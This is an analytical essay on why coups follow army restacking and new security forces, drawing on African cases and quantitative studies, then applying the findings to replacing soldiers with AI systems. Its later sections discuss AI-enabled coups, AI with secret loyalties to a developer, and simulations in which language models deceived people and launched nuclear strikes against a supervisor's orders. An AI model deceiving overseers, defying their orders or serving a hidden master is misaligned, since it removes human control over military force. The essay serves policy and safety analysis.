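Mohamed Bazoum succeeded Mahamadou Issoufou, a Hausa, as president of Niger in April 2021 after an election. Bazoum came from an Arab minority that may be only 0.5 percent of the population, and opponents had long called him a foreigner. Olayinka Ajala, a lecturer in politics, writes in The Conversation that Niger made military appointments along ethnic lines. Issoufou had introduced quotas to bring in Tuareg and other minority soldiers, but Ajala told ADF that an officer needs 20 to 30 years to become a general, so Hausa officers still led the army.

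Ajala also heard of rumours that Bazoum was about to restructure the military and remove General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of the presidential guard. Tchiani, who therefore had reason to expect dismissal, overthrew him well within four years of power passing to another group.

The evidence for ethnic restacking is weaker. Oman Observer's *Complex dynamics of Niger's coup* (2023) also mentions a plan to replace Tchiani, but dismissing one general threatens him personally, as a court case threatened Amin in 1971. Bazoum's own people were too few to fill an officer corps. He could have promoted other minorities faster, and Hausa officers might have feared that, but rumour is not enough to show that he planned it. The Hausa are Niger's largest ethnic group, so their prominence among the generals does not prove that anyone had stacked the army. If nobody had, Niger belongs with the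 handovers in which only the president's group changed, most of which led to no coup attempt.

Bazoum's more immediate weakness was that he relied on a guard his predecessor had left him. By the time of the coup, Tchiani had commanded it for twelve years, most of them under Issoufou. Biya was in a similar position in Cameroon in 1984.

### Other coups since 2020

A presidential guard also carried out Gabon's coup in August 2023, just after officials declared President Ali Bongo the winner of an election. The Indian magazine Frontline calls it a "palace coup" that replaced the president but kept power within the ruling clan. No rival ethnic group was about to take over the army, and there is little sign that Bongo was replacing its officers. The disputed election and rivalry among insiders explain the coup better.

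In Chad, rebels fatally wounded President Idriss Déby in April 2021, and generals installed his son Mahamat instead of the civilian whom the constitution named as successor. Officers who owed their posts to the Déby family had good reason to stop an outsider from taking control of the army. The theory could therefore explain this coup as a way to prevent a handover, but the generals may also have acted because rebels were advancing on the capital.

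War explains more in Mali and Burkina Faso. Soldiers took power in Mali in 2020 and in Burkina Faso in January 2022 after civilian governments had failed to contain jihadist insurgents. Eight months later, other officers overthrew Burkina Faso's new military ruler, accusing him of the same failure. Mali's second coup, in May 2021, is closer to Harkness's mechanism, because it came when the interim president dropped from his cabinet two members of the group that had led the first coup. But they were losing their places as members of a military faction, and there is no good evidence that their ethnicity was the reason.

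The other two coups of 2021 had political causes. Guinea's president had changed the constitution and won a third term. In Sudan, generals removed the civilians they shared power with, shortly before a civilian was due to chair the ruling council. The Sudanese officers were defending their position, but the threat to it was civilian control of the whole army.

*Beyond Coup Events* (2026), a paper by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), examines the coups of 2025 and attributes none of them to restacking. In Madagascar, young people protested for weeks over water and electricity cuts before an army unit joined them and took power in October. In Guinea-Bissau, senior officers detained President Umaro Sissoco Embaló in November, the day before officials were to announce the results of a disputed election. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, calls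 this a "ceremonial coup". In Benin, soldiers briefly seized the state broadcaster in December and complained about neglect of the army's dead and insecurity in the north, where militants had killed 54 soldiers in April. Loyal troops defeated the attempt with Nigerian help.

Niger had another coup attempt on 29 August 2026, this time against Tchiani. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes how young soldiers took hostages at the capital's air base and fought loyal troops near the presidential palace. Some came from the areas worst hit by jihadist attacks, and about a week earlier at least 18 soldiers had reportedly died in one such attack. The mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them and held the base for hours, until Russian forces intervened on the ground and from the air.

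Favouritism contributed to this revolt. *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the guard had received the best equipment and the safest postings since the 2023 coup, while regular units took heavy losses. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou adds in *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) that officers with personal ties to Tchiani had risen to sensitive posts. Soldiers at the Termit garrison had already mutinied in 2025 over poor living conditions and short supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. But neither article describes an attempt to replace one ethnic group with another, and the soldiers had more reason to fear being killed at the front than losing their commissions.

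The region's military rulers have also carried out purges. Mali's government arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel after an alleged plot in August 2025, and later forced several high-ranking officers to retire. Tchiani replaced his chief of staff two weeks after the 2026 mutiny. Even where rulers don't choose targets by ethnicity, officers who expect to be purged next could respond as Harkness predicts, by attempting a coup.

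A list of coups cannot test the handover finding, because it leaves out handovers that no coup attempt followed. Kenya's presidency went from Uhuru Kenyatta, a Kikuyu, to William Ruto, a Kalenjin, in September 2022, and there was no open coup attempt in the next four years. In Sierra Leone, power passed from a northerner to a southerner in April 2018. Gunmen attacked barracks and prisons in the capital in November 2023, in what the government called an attempted coup, but that was more than five years after the handover. Both countries had a history of ethnic armies, and which row of Harkness's table each country belongs in depends on whether its army was still stacked at the handover.

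## Worldwide studies of new security forces and the timing of purges

In most of the African cases, the rulers who threatened their officers' careers also favoured an ethnic group, so it is unclear from these cases whether officers rebelled against the favouritism or against being replaced. Rulers in Latin America, Asia and the Middle East have also built forces to rival their armies, often with no ethnic purpose. If coups tend to follow the creation of those forces too, officers can feel threatened enough to rebel even without ethnic favouritism.

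In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) and a book published two years later, the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied whether counterweights protect the rulers who build them. In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin explained that a force outside the army's command counts as a counterweight only if it has access to the places that plotters need to seize. A frontier police force hundreds of miles from the capital would not qualify.

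De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, describes using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. The data cover who supervised, staffed and equipped each force, and where it was stationed. Many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who built counterweights and stayed in power, which makes it hard to tell whether the counterweights kept them there.

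### Fewer successful coups, but no fewer attempts

De Bruin finds that coup attempts against rulers with counterweights are less likely to succeed, but no less common. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

A new guard makes a ruler safer overall only if the fall in the success rate of coups outweighs the early rise in attempts. Suppose a ruler without a counterweight faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of overthrow is 2 percent. Suppose also that a new guard doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year and permanently cuts the success rate to 35 percent. The yearly risk of overthrow rises to 2.8 percent in the first year and then falls to 1.4 percent, so the later reductions outweigh the initial increase by the third year. If the recruits cannot yet fight in the first year, and half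 of that year's attempts still succeed, this takes until the fifth year.

Counterweights could defeat coups in two ways. Commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters in the army have trouble finding out who would join them. Guards also have a reason to fight, because a new government might disband them. De Bruin compared these explanations across sixteen coup attempts and found more evidence for the second. Twelve of the sixteen failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Much the same fear of losing their posts can turn army officers against a ruler.

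Guards can also keep plotters away from the ruler. Matthews (2025) finds in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* that coups are more likely to succeed when the plotters capture the leader, and that having a presidential guard seems to make capture less likely. But two armed forces that both have reason to fight can turn a coup into a war. The Strategy Bridge reports that De Bruin contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless 1963 coup with its 1965 coup, which escalated into civil war.

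The rise in coup attempts after a new force appears could partly reflect a danger that rulers had already noticed and created the force to counter. Harkness's count of coups has the same problem. De Bruin thinks the new forces do provoke coups but acknowledges that the data cannot rule out this other explanation.

The alternative explanation could account for much of the apparent effect. Suppose that alarmed rulers face a 12 percent yearly chance of an attempt and other rulers 4 percent. Suppose also that alarmed rulers account for half of new forces but only a tenth of ruler-years without a new force. The yearly chance of an attempt would then be 8 percent after a new force and 4.8 percent otherwise. New forces would seem to raise the risk by two-thirds even if no officer cared about them. Case histories can help because they may show what officers knew and feared before they acted.

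### Ghana under Nkrumah, 1960–1966

Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, at first relied on British officers for protection. In January 1959 a court martial tried Captain Benjamin Awhaitey over an alleged plot to kill Nkrumah, and Nkrumah's government concluded that it was safer to leave the British in command. Nkrumah later explained that British officers were unlikely to join a revolt because of their own loyalties and the trouble it would cause Britain (Baynham, 1985, *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*).

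The Congo crisis made Ghana's reliance on British officers embarrassing. Ghana sent a large contingent to the United Nations force there, and other African soldiers asked why white officers led it when Nkrumah was urging the Congolese to dismiss their Belgian officers. On 22 September 1961, Nkrumah dismissed the British commander and his entire British staff. This left the army under Ghanaian officers whom Nkrumah did not fully trust.

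The President's Own Guard Regiment began in October 1960 as a ceremonial unit, an idea that came from the office of the British chief of defence staff. After a grenade attack wounded Nkrumah in August 1962, he ordered a second battalion. In 1963 he put the guard under a new National Security Service that answered to him. The service also ran a military intelligence branch that checked on officers' loyalty. One officer told Baynham that he and his colleagues watched what they said over beer if an intelligence man was nearby.

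Regular officers resented the guard's Soviet armoured cars, artillery and new rifles while some of their own men lacked clothing and equipment. The guard's commander, Lieutenant-Colonel Zanlerigu, insisted that he took orders directly from Nkrumah. The chief of defence staff, Major-General Stephen Otu, protested that an army could not have two chains of command. In July 1965 Nkrumah formally removed the guard from the army's command and dismissed Otu and his deputy, Joseph Ankrah.

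Nkrumah then asked parliament to authorise a popular militia, officially to help free Rhodesia. According to De Bruin (2020), army officers saw these plans as evidence that he meant to replace them. (Her account dates the request to late 1966, which must be a slip, because the coup came in February 1966.) They also heard that the guard might grow to between three and five battalions. It had about 50 officers and 1,200 men, and only two companies of its second battalion existed.

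On 24 February 1966 Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka's troops moved on Accra from Kumasi while Nkrumah was on a trip to Vietnam and the army's most senior officers were in Addis Ababa. About 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 took part, fewer than half the number in the presidential guard. They quickly took the presidential palace, the defence ministry and the radio station. They overthrew the government but could not capture Nkrumah because he was abroad.

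In a speech explaining the coup, the police commissioner, John Harlley, accused Nkrumah of raising a private army and secretly deciding to replace the national army with a militia of "fanatics". His account closely matches the theory, but he was justifying a coup he had helped carry out. Baynham's evidence about resentment also comes largely from officers who joined the coup or served after it. The dismissals and the guard's removal from army command are better evidence, because they happened seven months before the coup and every senior officer knew about them.

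The political scientist Robert Dowse doubts that shortages were the main motive, since Ghana's forces were neither badly paid nor badly equipped by African standards. He points instead to the plotters' fear that Nkrumah would come to favour the guard over regular units, and to their resentment of his interference. Nkrumah blamed the American, British and West German embassies. He also repeated an allegation that the American ambassador had offered the plotters thirteen million dollars but, as First observes, did not say who had made it. Foreign encouragement could have made officers bolder, but it would not explain why they already feared for the army's future.

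Ethnicity played some part in the coup. Baynham finds that northerners and members of Nkrumah's own group, the Nzima, held all the sensitive posts in the new security forces, and De Bruin describes the plotters as a coalition of Ga and Ewe officers. Ankrah, whom Nkrumah had dismissed and who headed the new government, was a Ga. But another leading plotter, Akwasi Afrifa, was an Ashanti, and a militia that replaced the army would have ended the careers of officers from every group. It would also have threatened the northerners who filled most of the infantry's ranks. Ghana is therefore fairly good evidence that the prospect of replacement can provoke a coup even when the ruler does not plan to hand the army to his own group.

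Ghana also shows how hard it is to assign a start date to a new force. A study that counted the guard as new only in 1960 would not link it to the 1966 coup. Officers had tolerated it as a ceremonial unit, but they grew more alarmed as Nkrumah enlarged it, armed it and removed it from the army.

### Militias, police and guards

De Bruin compares Nkrumah with rulers in similar political and economic conditions who also built counterweights. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone created paramilitary police and kept power. In Mali, Modibo Keita built up a popular militia and governed for eight years after independence, but young officers under Lieutenant Moussa Traoré overthrew him in November 1968. Baynham writes that the officers wanted to curb the militia.

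The worldwide data partly support a distinction between kinds of force. According to The Strategy Bridge, new popular militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect. This may be because police have their own work, whereas a militia that claims to defend the country can take over the army's. An intelligence service may alarm officers because plotters have less time to act if they expect it to find them soon.

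The result for presidential guards does not establish that they are harmless. If a data set contained 60 new guards, and coup attempts occurred in 4 percent of ordinary years, two or three attempts would be expected by chance. Even if guards doubled the risk, there would probably be about five, too few to distinguish a real effect from chance. Ghana's officers regarded their president's guard as harmful.

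Cuba is a doubtful example of police forces being safe to create. Castro's guerrillas had defeated the old army before he built the new forces, so its officers could not resist. Castro also raised a large popular militia in 1959, the kind of force that appears dangerous in the worldwide data. The type of force may have mattered less than who commanded the regular army when the new force appeared.

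Other coups against rival forces had no obvious connection with ethnic restacking. Baynham lists Peru and Venezuela in 1948, Algeria in 1965 and Congo-Brazzaville in 1968. In Algeria, Ben Bella was forming a people's militia when Boumediene, a fellow member of the independence movement, overthrew him.

These coups and the worldwide data suggest that replacement can be dangerous whatever the ethnicity of the recruits, but ethnicity may still matter. A Mende or Kikuyu guard may alarm more officers than a mixed one, because officers outside the group would conclude that loyal service will not save their careers. A direct test would compare new forces recruited from the ruler's group with equally large mixed forces.

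### Studies with different results

Powell concludes in a dissertation that coup-proofing, or measures that make coups harder to carry out, is an effective way to prevent them. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, summarises Powell's results and several others that conflict with De Bruin's.

| Study | What it measured | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruin | Existing counterweights | No fewer | Less likely |
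| De Bruin | Creation of a new force | More likely the next year | Not the main test |
| Powell | Paramilitary troops relative to the army | Less likely | Less likely |
| Powell | Number of effective military organisations | No effect | No effect |
| Böhmelt and Pilster | Balance between military organisations | Fall, then rise | No effect |

Böhmelt and Pilster find that the risk of a coup attempt is lowest when a country has about two equally strong military organisations. Further division seems to raise the risk again.

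Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the studies measure. A ruler with many paramilitary troops has usually had years to recruit them, so Powell's ratio mostly reflects forces that have survived their vulnerable early period, while De Bruin's measure of new forces covers that period. Both results would be correct if a force provoked coup attempts while it was small and deterred them once it was large. This would not explain why the studies disagree about whether established counterweights make coups less likely to succeed.

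### When rulers purge

Sudduth tested whether rulers wait to purge their officers until the officers are weak, rather than purging when they most fear a coup, as many scholars have assumed. The study uses reports of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Each observation is one leader's year in office, and 320 of the 3,200 observations include a purge. Purges include only the removal of suspected rivals, not dismissals for incompetence or the punishment of officers who fought against the ruler during the coup that brought him to power.

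The test uses the period just after a successful coup as a time when officers are weak. The coup shows everyone that enough armed men supported the new ruler to defeat the last one. An officer who dislikes the new ruler therefore expects few colleagues to join a plot, and stays quiet. Officers can rely on this information less over time, because the ruler's supporters drift away.

Compared with other dictators, rulers who took power by coup were significantly less likely to be overthrown during roughly their first three years, and significantly more likely to purge during roughly their first six. Rulers who came to power in other ways were in most danger at the start, when they were also least likely to purge.

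Sudduth also estimated each ruler's yearly risk of overthrow and compared it with the country's usual level. Rulers purged more when the risk was below that level, and were then more likely to target the highest ranks. In one model, the odds of a more senior purge fall by about 9 percent for each rise of one percentage point in risk. The model's odds ratio of 0.0001 is for a rise from zero risk to certainty, which no ruler experiences within a year.

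Comparing each country with its own usual level helps to reconcile this result with the older view. Countries where coups are common may well have more purges overall, as that view predicts, even if their rulers wait for a year when the risk of a coup is low. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge*, add that dictators are more likely to purge the powerful members of the regime's first generation. This can be consistent with Sudduth's result, because a ruler can wait until officers as a group are unable to act and then remove the most dangerous individuals.

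However, Sudduth's measure of danger counts only successful coups, so a year that appears quiet may still include failed attempts. A few months after Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three officers who had belonged to the group behind his coup. One of them, Major el Atta, later tried to overthrow him, but loyal troops defeated the attempt. Nimeiry's survival supports the claim that a new military ruler can withstand the reaction to a purge, although his purge still provoked a coup attempt.

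Unlike Nimeiry, most of Africa's first presidents came to power through elections or negotiations with the colonial power, so they had no recent victory as evidence that the army supported them. If the pattern in Sudduth's data also held in the early 1960s, presidents who began restacking soon after taking office did so when officers were most able to resist.

### After a failed coup

A failed coup can give a ruler the same kind of opportunity as a successful one, because it shows that enough soldiers were willing to defend him and reveals some of those who were not. About half of coup attempts fail, so many rulers have had this chance.

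In *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, Kyzym (2025) asks how dictators manage to build counterweights when the army might retaliate, and concludes that they build more after surviving a coup. The study uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes in countries that had a failed coup with changes in those that did not. For example, if the average number of counterweights rose from 2 to 2.5 in the first group and from 2 to 2.2 in the second over the same years, the estimated effect of the failed coup would be 0.3, the part of the rise that the general trend does not explain.

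Kyzym finds a statistically significant but moderate increase. The method relies on the assumption that the two groups would have followed similar trends if no coup had occurred. That assumption would fail if, for example, rulers had already begun building a guard and the guard provoked the coup. Some of the later growth would then have been planned before the coup. Nkrumah's guard was already growing before the 1966 coup and would probably have kept growing if the coup had failed.

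Rulers can also use a failed coup to concentrate power. They can accuse rivals of involvement, replace them with personal followers and take sole control of appointments they once shared with other regime leaders. De Bruin notes that after Turkey's failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan purged the armed forces and the public service, arrested opponents and closed media organisations. Colleagues who might normally have objected risked looking like sympathisers of the plotters.

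One purge may make the next easier, because it removes officers who could have resisted. Sudduth finds that rulers who had carried out more purges were more likely to purge again. Temperament could explain some of this, since a suspicious ruler will purge often whether or not each purge makes the next one safer. Either way, a failed coup does not reliably start a coup trap, because it can also leave officers too weak to try again.

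### The purges that rulers avoid

The caution that Sudduth describes makes purging look safer than it is, because rulers do not attempt the most dangerous purges. The table gives invented figures for 100 rulers who all want to purge their officers.

| Officers' position | Rulers | Chance of a coup attempt without a purge | Chance with a purge | Rulers who go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 2% | 5% | 60 |
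| Strong | 40 | 10% | 40% | 5 |

The five rulers in the bottom row who purge have misjudged their officers. Purges raise the risk of a coup attempt in both rows. If all 100 rulers purged, 19 percent would face an attempt, compared with about 5 percent if none did. But a researcher who compared the rulers who purge with those who hold back would conclude that purges slightly reduce the risk, because about 5 of the 65 who purge face an attempt, or 7.7 percent, compared with 10 percent of the 35 who hold back.

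This could help explain why Roessler found fewer coup attempts after rulers excluded rivals, while Harkness found more where rulers restacked their armies. Adjusting for income, time in office and earlier coups would remove only part of the bias, because a ruler also has informers' reports and private knowledge of his commanders that no data set contains.

The same selection problem affects studies of new forces. Guards look more dangerous than they are if frightened rulers rush to create them, and safer than they are if patient rulers wait until a coup has failed. Kyzym's result suggests that enough rulers wait to affect the estimates, so De Bruin's could be too high or too low.

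Larger data sets alone will not solve this problem. *Purging Militaries* describes one with 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005, but it too includes only purges that rulers decided to risk. Stronger evidence would come from rulers who had to replace officers at a time they did not choose, for instance because a peace agreement set a deadline for merging two armies. Archives might also reveal purges that rulers planned but abandoned, and the reports about their officers that led them to do so.

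## What the transition period implies for replacing soldiers with AI systems

No country has replaced its army with AI systems, so the African evidence applies to automation only by analogy. The analogy rests on the transition period, when a government automating its army would also depend on armed people who could see that they were being replaced. Harkness's theory is about human recruits replacing human officers, and nobody can yet test whether it extends to machines.

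Replacing soldiers with AI systems could lead to a coup in two ways. Officers who expect to lose their commands might stage one while they still can, as in Harkness's theory. Or a few people who control the new force might use it to seize power, because machines might carry out orders that soldiers would refuse.

### Military automation in late 2026

The United States is adding autonomous weapons to forces that still consist of human soldiers. Asked in an interview whether the military would equip its troops with AI or replace them with autonomous systems, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth answered "both", according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*.

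In October 2026 the US Navy announced its first deployment of an unmanned vessel to support an aircraft carrier strike group (Vincent 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). A month earlier it had created a centre to work out how to use unmanned craft in battle (Harper 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, has its own autonomous warfare command and plans to use it against cartels and after disasters, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth signals new autonomous warfare sub unified command*.

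The U.S. government wants to buy many more of these systems. MeriTalk reports a proposed budget of $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, and Hegseth asked for $50 billion to expand production (Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The two sums may overlap. President Trump had already told the military in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver (2026), *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that American formations should expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper (2026), *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

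Control over these weapons is moving towards the defence secretary's office. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to have "service-like authorities" and that each military department will create new career paths for people who operate autonomous weapons.

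The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command should begin work by 1 October 2027. Until then, the two leaders of its planning team report directly to Hegseth. Their 30 November memo sets a 7 January deadline for nominating a commander, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

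People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so it is hard to say how much of any army is autonomous. For the risk of a coup, the useful distinction is whether an order has to go through a person who could refuse it. A remotely piloted drone has such a person, but a machine that chooses how to carry out a general's order may not.

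The United States and China have said little about who should command AI systems that replace soldiers. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi calling for AI that "always remains under human control" but does not mention weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

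Even a strict version of this rule would do little to prevent coups, because a president who orders robots to surround parliament is a human making a military decision. The rule is meant for machines that might start a war by themselves. Preventing coups would require limits on how much force any one person can command.

### Why a ruler might want such a force

Even dictators need other people to fight and govern for them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this need, because a head of state could replace soldiers with machines that obey one person. In one of its scenarios, officials hurriedly buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but their training does not specify which takes priority, so in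 some situations they carry out illegal orders that could enable a coup.

Forethought also describes secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve the army but works for someone outside the chain of command. That person is most likely an executive at the company that developed the system. Both dangers required AI much more advanced than anything available when the report came out in April 2025.

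*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks on a ruler that automating the security forces would weaken. Soldiers and police can overthrow a government that mistreats them, or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders. Unlike human officials, AI systems that stay under control do not build their own power bases.

Autocrats may be the most drawn to replacing soldiers with AI systems. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College and give their personal views, argue that totalitarian governments see their own armies as a threat and that autonomous weapons would reduce their dependence on soldiers. They also expect shrinking populations and fear of the United States to push Russia and China towards such weapons. They give no example of a government that automated to prevent a coup, so this is an argument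 about incentives. But it fits the African record, in which about a third of leaders chose soldiers by ethnicity to make their forces more loyal.

Shared ethnicity gave those rulers only some of the obedience they wanted. In Uganda, two Kakwa officers reportedly plotted against Amin, a fellow Kakwa, when he began to favour foreigners. A robot has no career to protect, so it would lack that motive. But the ruler would still depend on the people who update and repair the machines. General Tchiani had commanded Niger's presidential guard for twelve years when he overthrew the president, and the engineers who maintain a robot guard could have a similar opportunity.

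### Would officers strike first?

In Harkness's theory, officers have reason to strike early when they expect to lose their posts but still command troops. They are more likely to do so if they cannot trust the ruler's promises and their replacements cannot yet fight. All of these conditions could hold while AI systems are replacing soldiers, though some would be weaker than they were in Africa.

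Officers could easily see automation coming, because governments announce budgets and deadlines for it. Whether they would feel threatened depends partly on rank. Machines will probably replace pilots, drivers and riflemen before they replace the majors and more senior officers who lead most coups.

If AI systems replaced his soldiers, a colonel could keep his salary but lose the battalion that gave him power. Ghana's officers seem to have feared a similar loss in 1966, even though Nkrumah was not handing the army to his own ethnic group. This suggests that officers may not need an ethnic threat to stage a coup.

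Automation could still have ethnic effects. Colonial recruiters often took soldiers from poor regions with few other jobs. Where an army still recruits that way, automating it would take wages and influence from those regions, and officers from there might suspect that this was the purpose. This is an inference from colonial recruitment patterns, and no case exists yet.

The old army would keep its weapons for at least part of the changeover, because the government would need it to defend against foreign enemies until the AI systems were ready. Nyerere could build a new army in Tanganyika because British troops had already disarmed the mutineers, but a major military power has no protector that could do the same. Its government might try to disable the army's equipment instead. Forethought describes a coup in which someone with superior hacking tools shuts down some military systems and takes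 over others. Similar tools might disarm officers who rely on networked weapons, but would do little against infantry with rifles.

An AI force might be ready to fight much sooner than the new forces in Africa were. New officers there needed many years to reach senior rank, but engineers can copy an AI system as soon as they have trained it. An AI force would still need factories, spare parts and tests, and the American plan allows a year just to get the new command working.

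In a more extreme scenario from Forethought, a head of state or company executive uses AI to design and build weapons so quickly, and with so few people, that nobody notices. Officers cannot pre-empt a force they do not know about, so a secret build-up could remove almost all the danger that displaced officers pose. But it would also give one person an army that no one else had inspected.

Officers would also have little reason to trust promises about their future. This commitment problem could be worse than it was under restacking, because African rulers who replaced their officers still needed soldiers and had to keep them reasonably content. A ruler with a fully automated force would need none. McMahon and Slantchev's argument that governments keep paying soldiers who remain a threat would then no longer reassure officers.

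Countries with independent courts have an advantage here, because they can write pensions into law and officers may trust a judge more than a minister to enforce them. Timing also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after very advanced AI arrives, are possible only if people work on them beforehand. By the same reasoning, officers would get better terms if they negotiated while they still commanded troops.

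### How the two dangers overlap

The earlier example of officers deciding whether to attempt a coup also applies to automation, with the same values for a coup, a secure post and a purge. Suppose the officers' chance of success starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.05 each time the government automates another 5 percent of the force, and that a small group can seize power once machines loyal to it make up 10 percent of the force. All these figures are invented.

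| Share of the force automated | Officers' chance of success | Officers strike if they put the chance of a purge above | Enough machines for a small group to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.4 | No |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.6 | No |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 15% | 0.35 | They never strike | Yes |
| 50% | Lower still | They never strike | Yes |

The machines become a danger at 10 percent and remain one after the officers stop being a danger at 15 percent. Moving faster would give officers less time to act, but it would also mean that a small group could use the machines sooner, and it would leave less time to check whom the machines obey.

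The overlap depends on the invented figures. If a small group needed 40 percent of the force, neither danger would be present between 15 and 40 percent, and the government could use that interval to test the machines and decide who could command them.

### How much of the force is enough

Automating part of an army could be enough for a coup because plotters have seldom needed the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. In Ghana in 1966, about 500 out of 10,000 soldiers overthrew Nkrumah.

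In an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers do not want to fight one another and that each would like to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince the rest of the army that they have already won, for instance by taking the radio station and announcing that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it starts to look true. Davidson suggests that a tenth of an automated force, secretly loyal to the plotters, could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing.

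The outcome then depends on what the rest of the force does. Loyal units defeated the revolts in Kenya in 1982 and Cameroon in 1984. The 500 soldiers who carried out Ghana's coup might also have failed if the army's most senior officers had been in Accra to organise resistance.

Engineers might program military robots to stay inactive whenever there is a dispute over who governs. This apparently neutral rule would help a disloyal minority, which needs most of the military to stay passive while it seizes power. Robots that intervened would have to decide which side was lawful, and they might choose wrongly.

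Human soldiers are an unreliable check on coups. In Nigeria in January 1966, Nzeogwu's men followed him in Kaduna, but Ironsi won over the soldiers in Lagos. He could not have done so if the plotters had commanded obedient robots. Nzeogwu, however, could not have used robots that obeyed only the lawful government.

### Where the analogy is weak

The American plans suggest that serving officers may end up running the AI systems. The Autonomous Warfare Command would be part of the regular armed forces, so it would not be a counterweight in De Bruin's sense. Officers who moved into it would gain from automation, and those most likely to resent automation would be in branches that lost money and posts.

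A general who plans a coup today has to rely on colonels and captains, any of whom might refuse or inform the government. If he commanded enough autonomous weapons, he could do without most of these subordinates. Giving officers control of such weapons might therefore make them less afraid of automation but more able to carry out a coup for other reasons, such as ambition.

An army can also automate without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 10,000 officers who each serve for twenty years, so 500 retire annually. If it recruits only 250 a year, it will have 7,500 officers after a decade. Officers might worry about promotion, much as a southern lieutenant in Nigeria could have worried about the regional quotas, but there is little evidence that those quotas caused the majors' coup. Gradual change should provoke less resistance than a purge, but a government that is at war or fears falling behind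 a rival may not be willing to wait.

Established democracies rarely have military coups, and most of the African evidence comes from new states with weak institutions. Forethought attributes the difference to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. These attitudes are a good reason to doubt that American colonels would rebel over the purchase of drones. They offer less protection against a small group using an automated force to seize power, because the machines would replace the soldiers who hold them.

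Elected leaders can also overthrow a democracy by removing the checks on their power. Davidson tells Filan that these executive coups are more common than military ones, and gives Venezuela as the clearest example. An American president who tried this now could expect little help from the armed forces. But Davidson says it might be legal under current law to program military robots to follow the president's instructions.

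Rulers may also be wrong to assume that AI systems will obey them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which language models deceived people without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier in invented scenarios, so they do not show how a current military system would behave.

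A ruler who knew the machines were unreliable would have reason to keep human soldiers, which would lengthen the transition period. A ruler who did not know might carry out a coup with machines that later turned on him, a possibility Forethought also raises.

### Several suppliers and divided command

Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent developers, so that no single company could make the whole force secretly loyal to itself. African rulers divided their forces for a similar reason. De Bruin's worldwide results suggest that coups against rulers with such counterweights are less likely to succeed but no less common.

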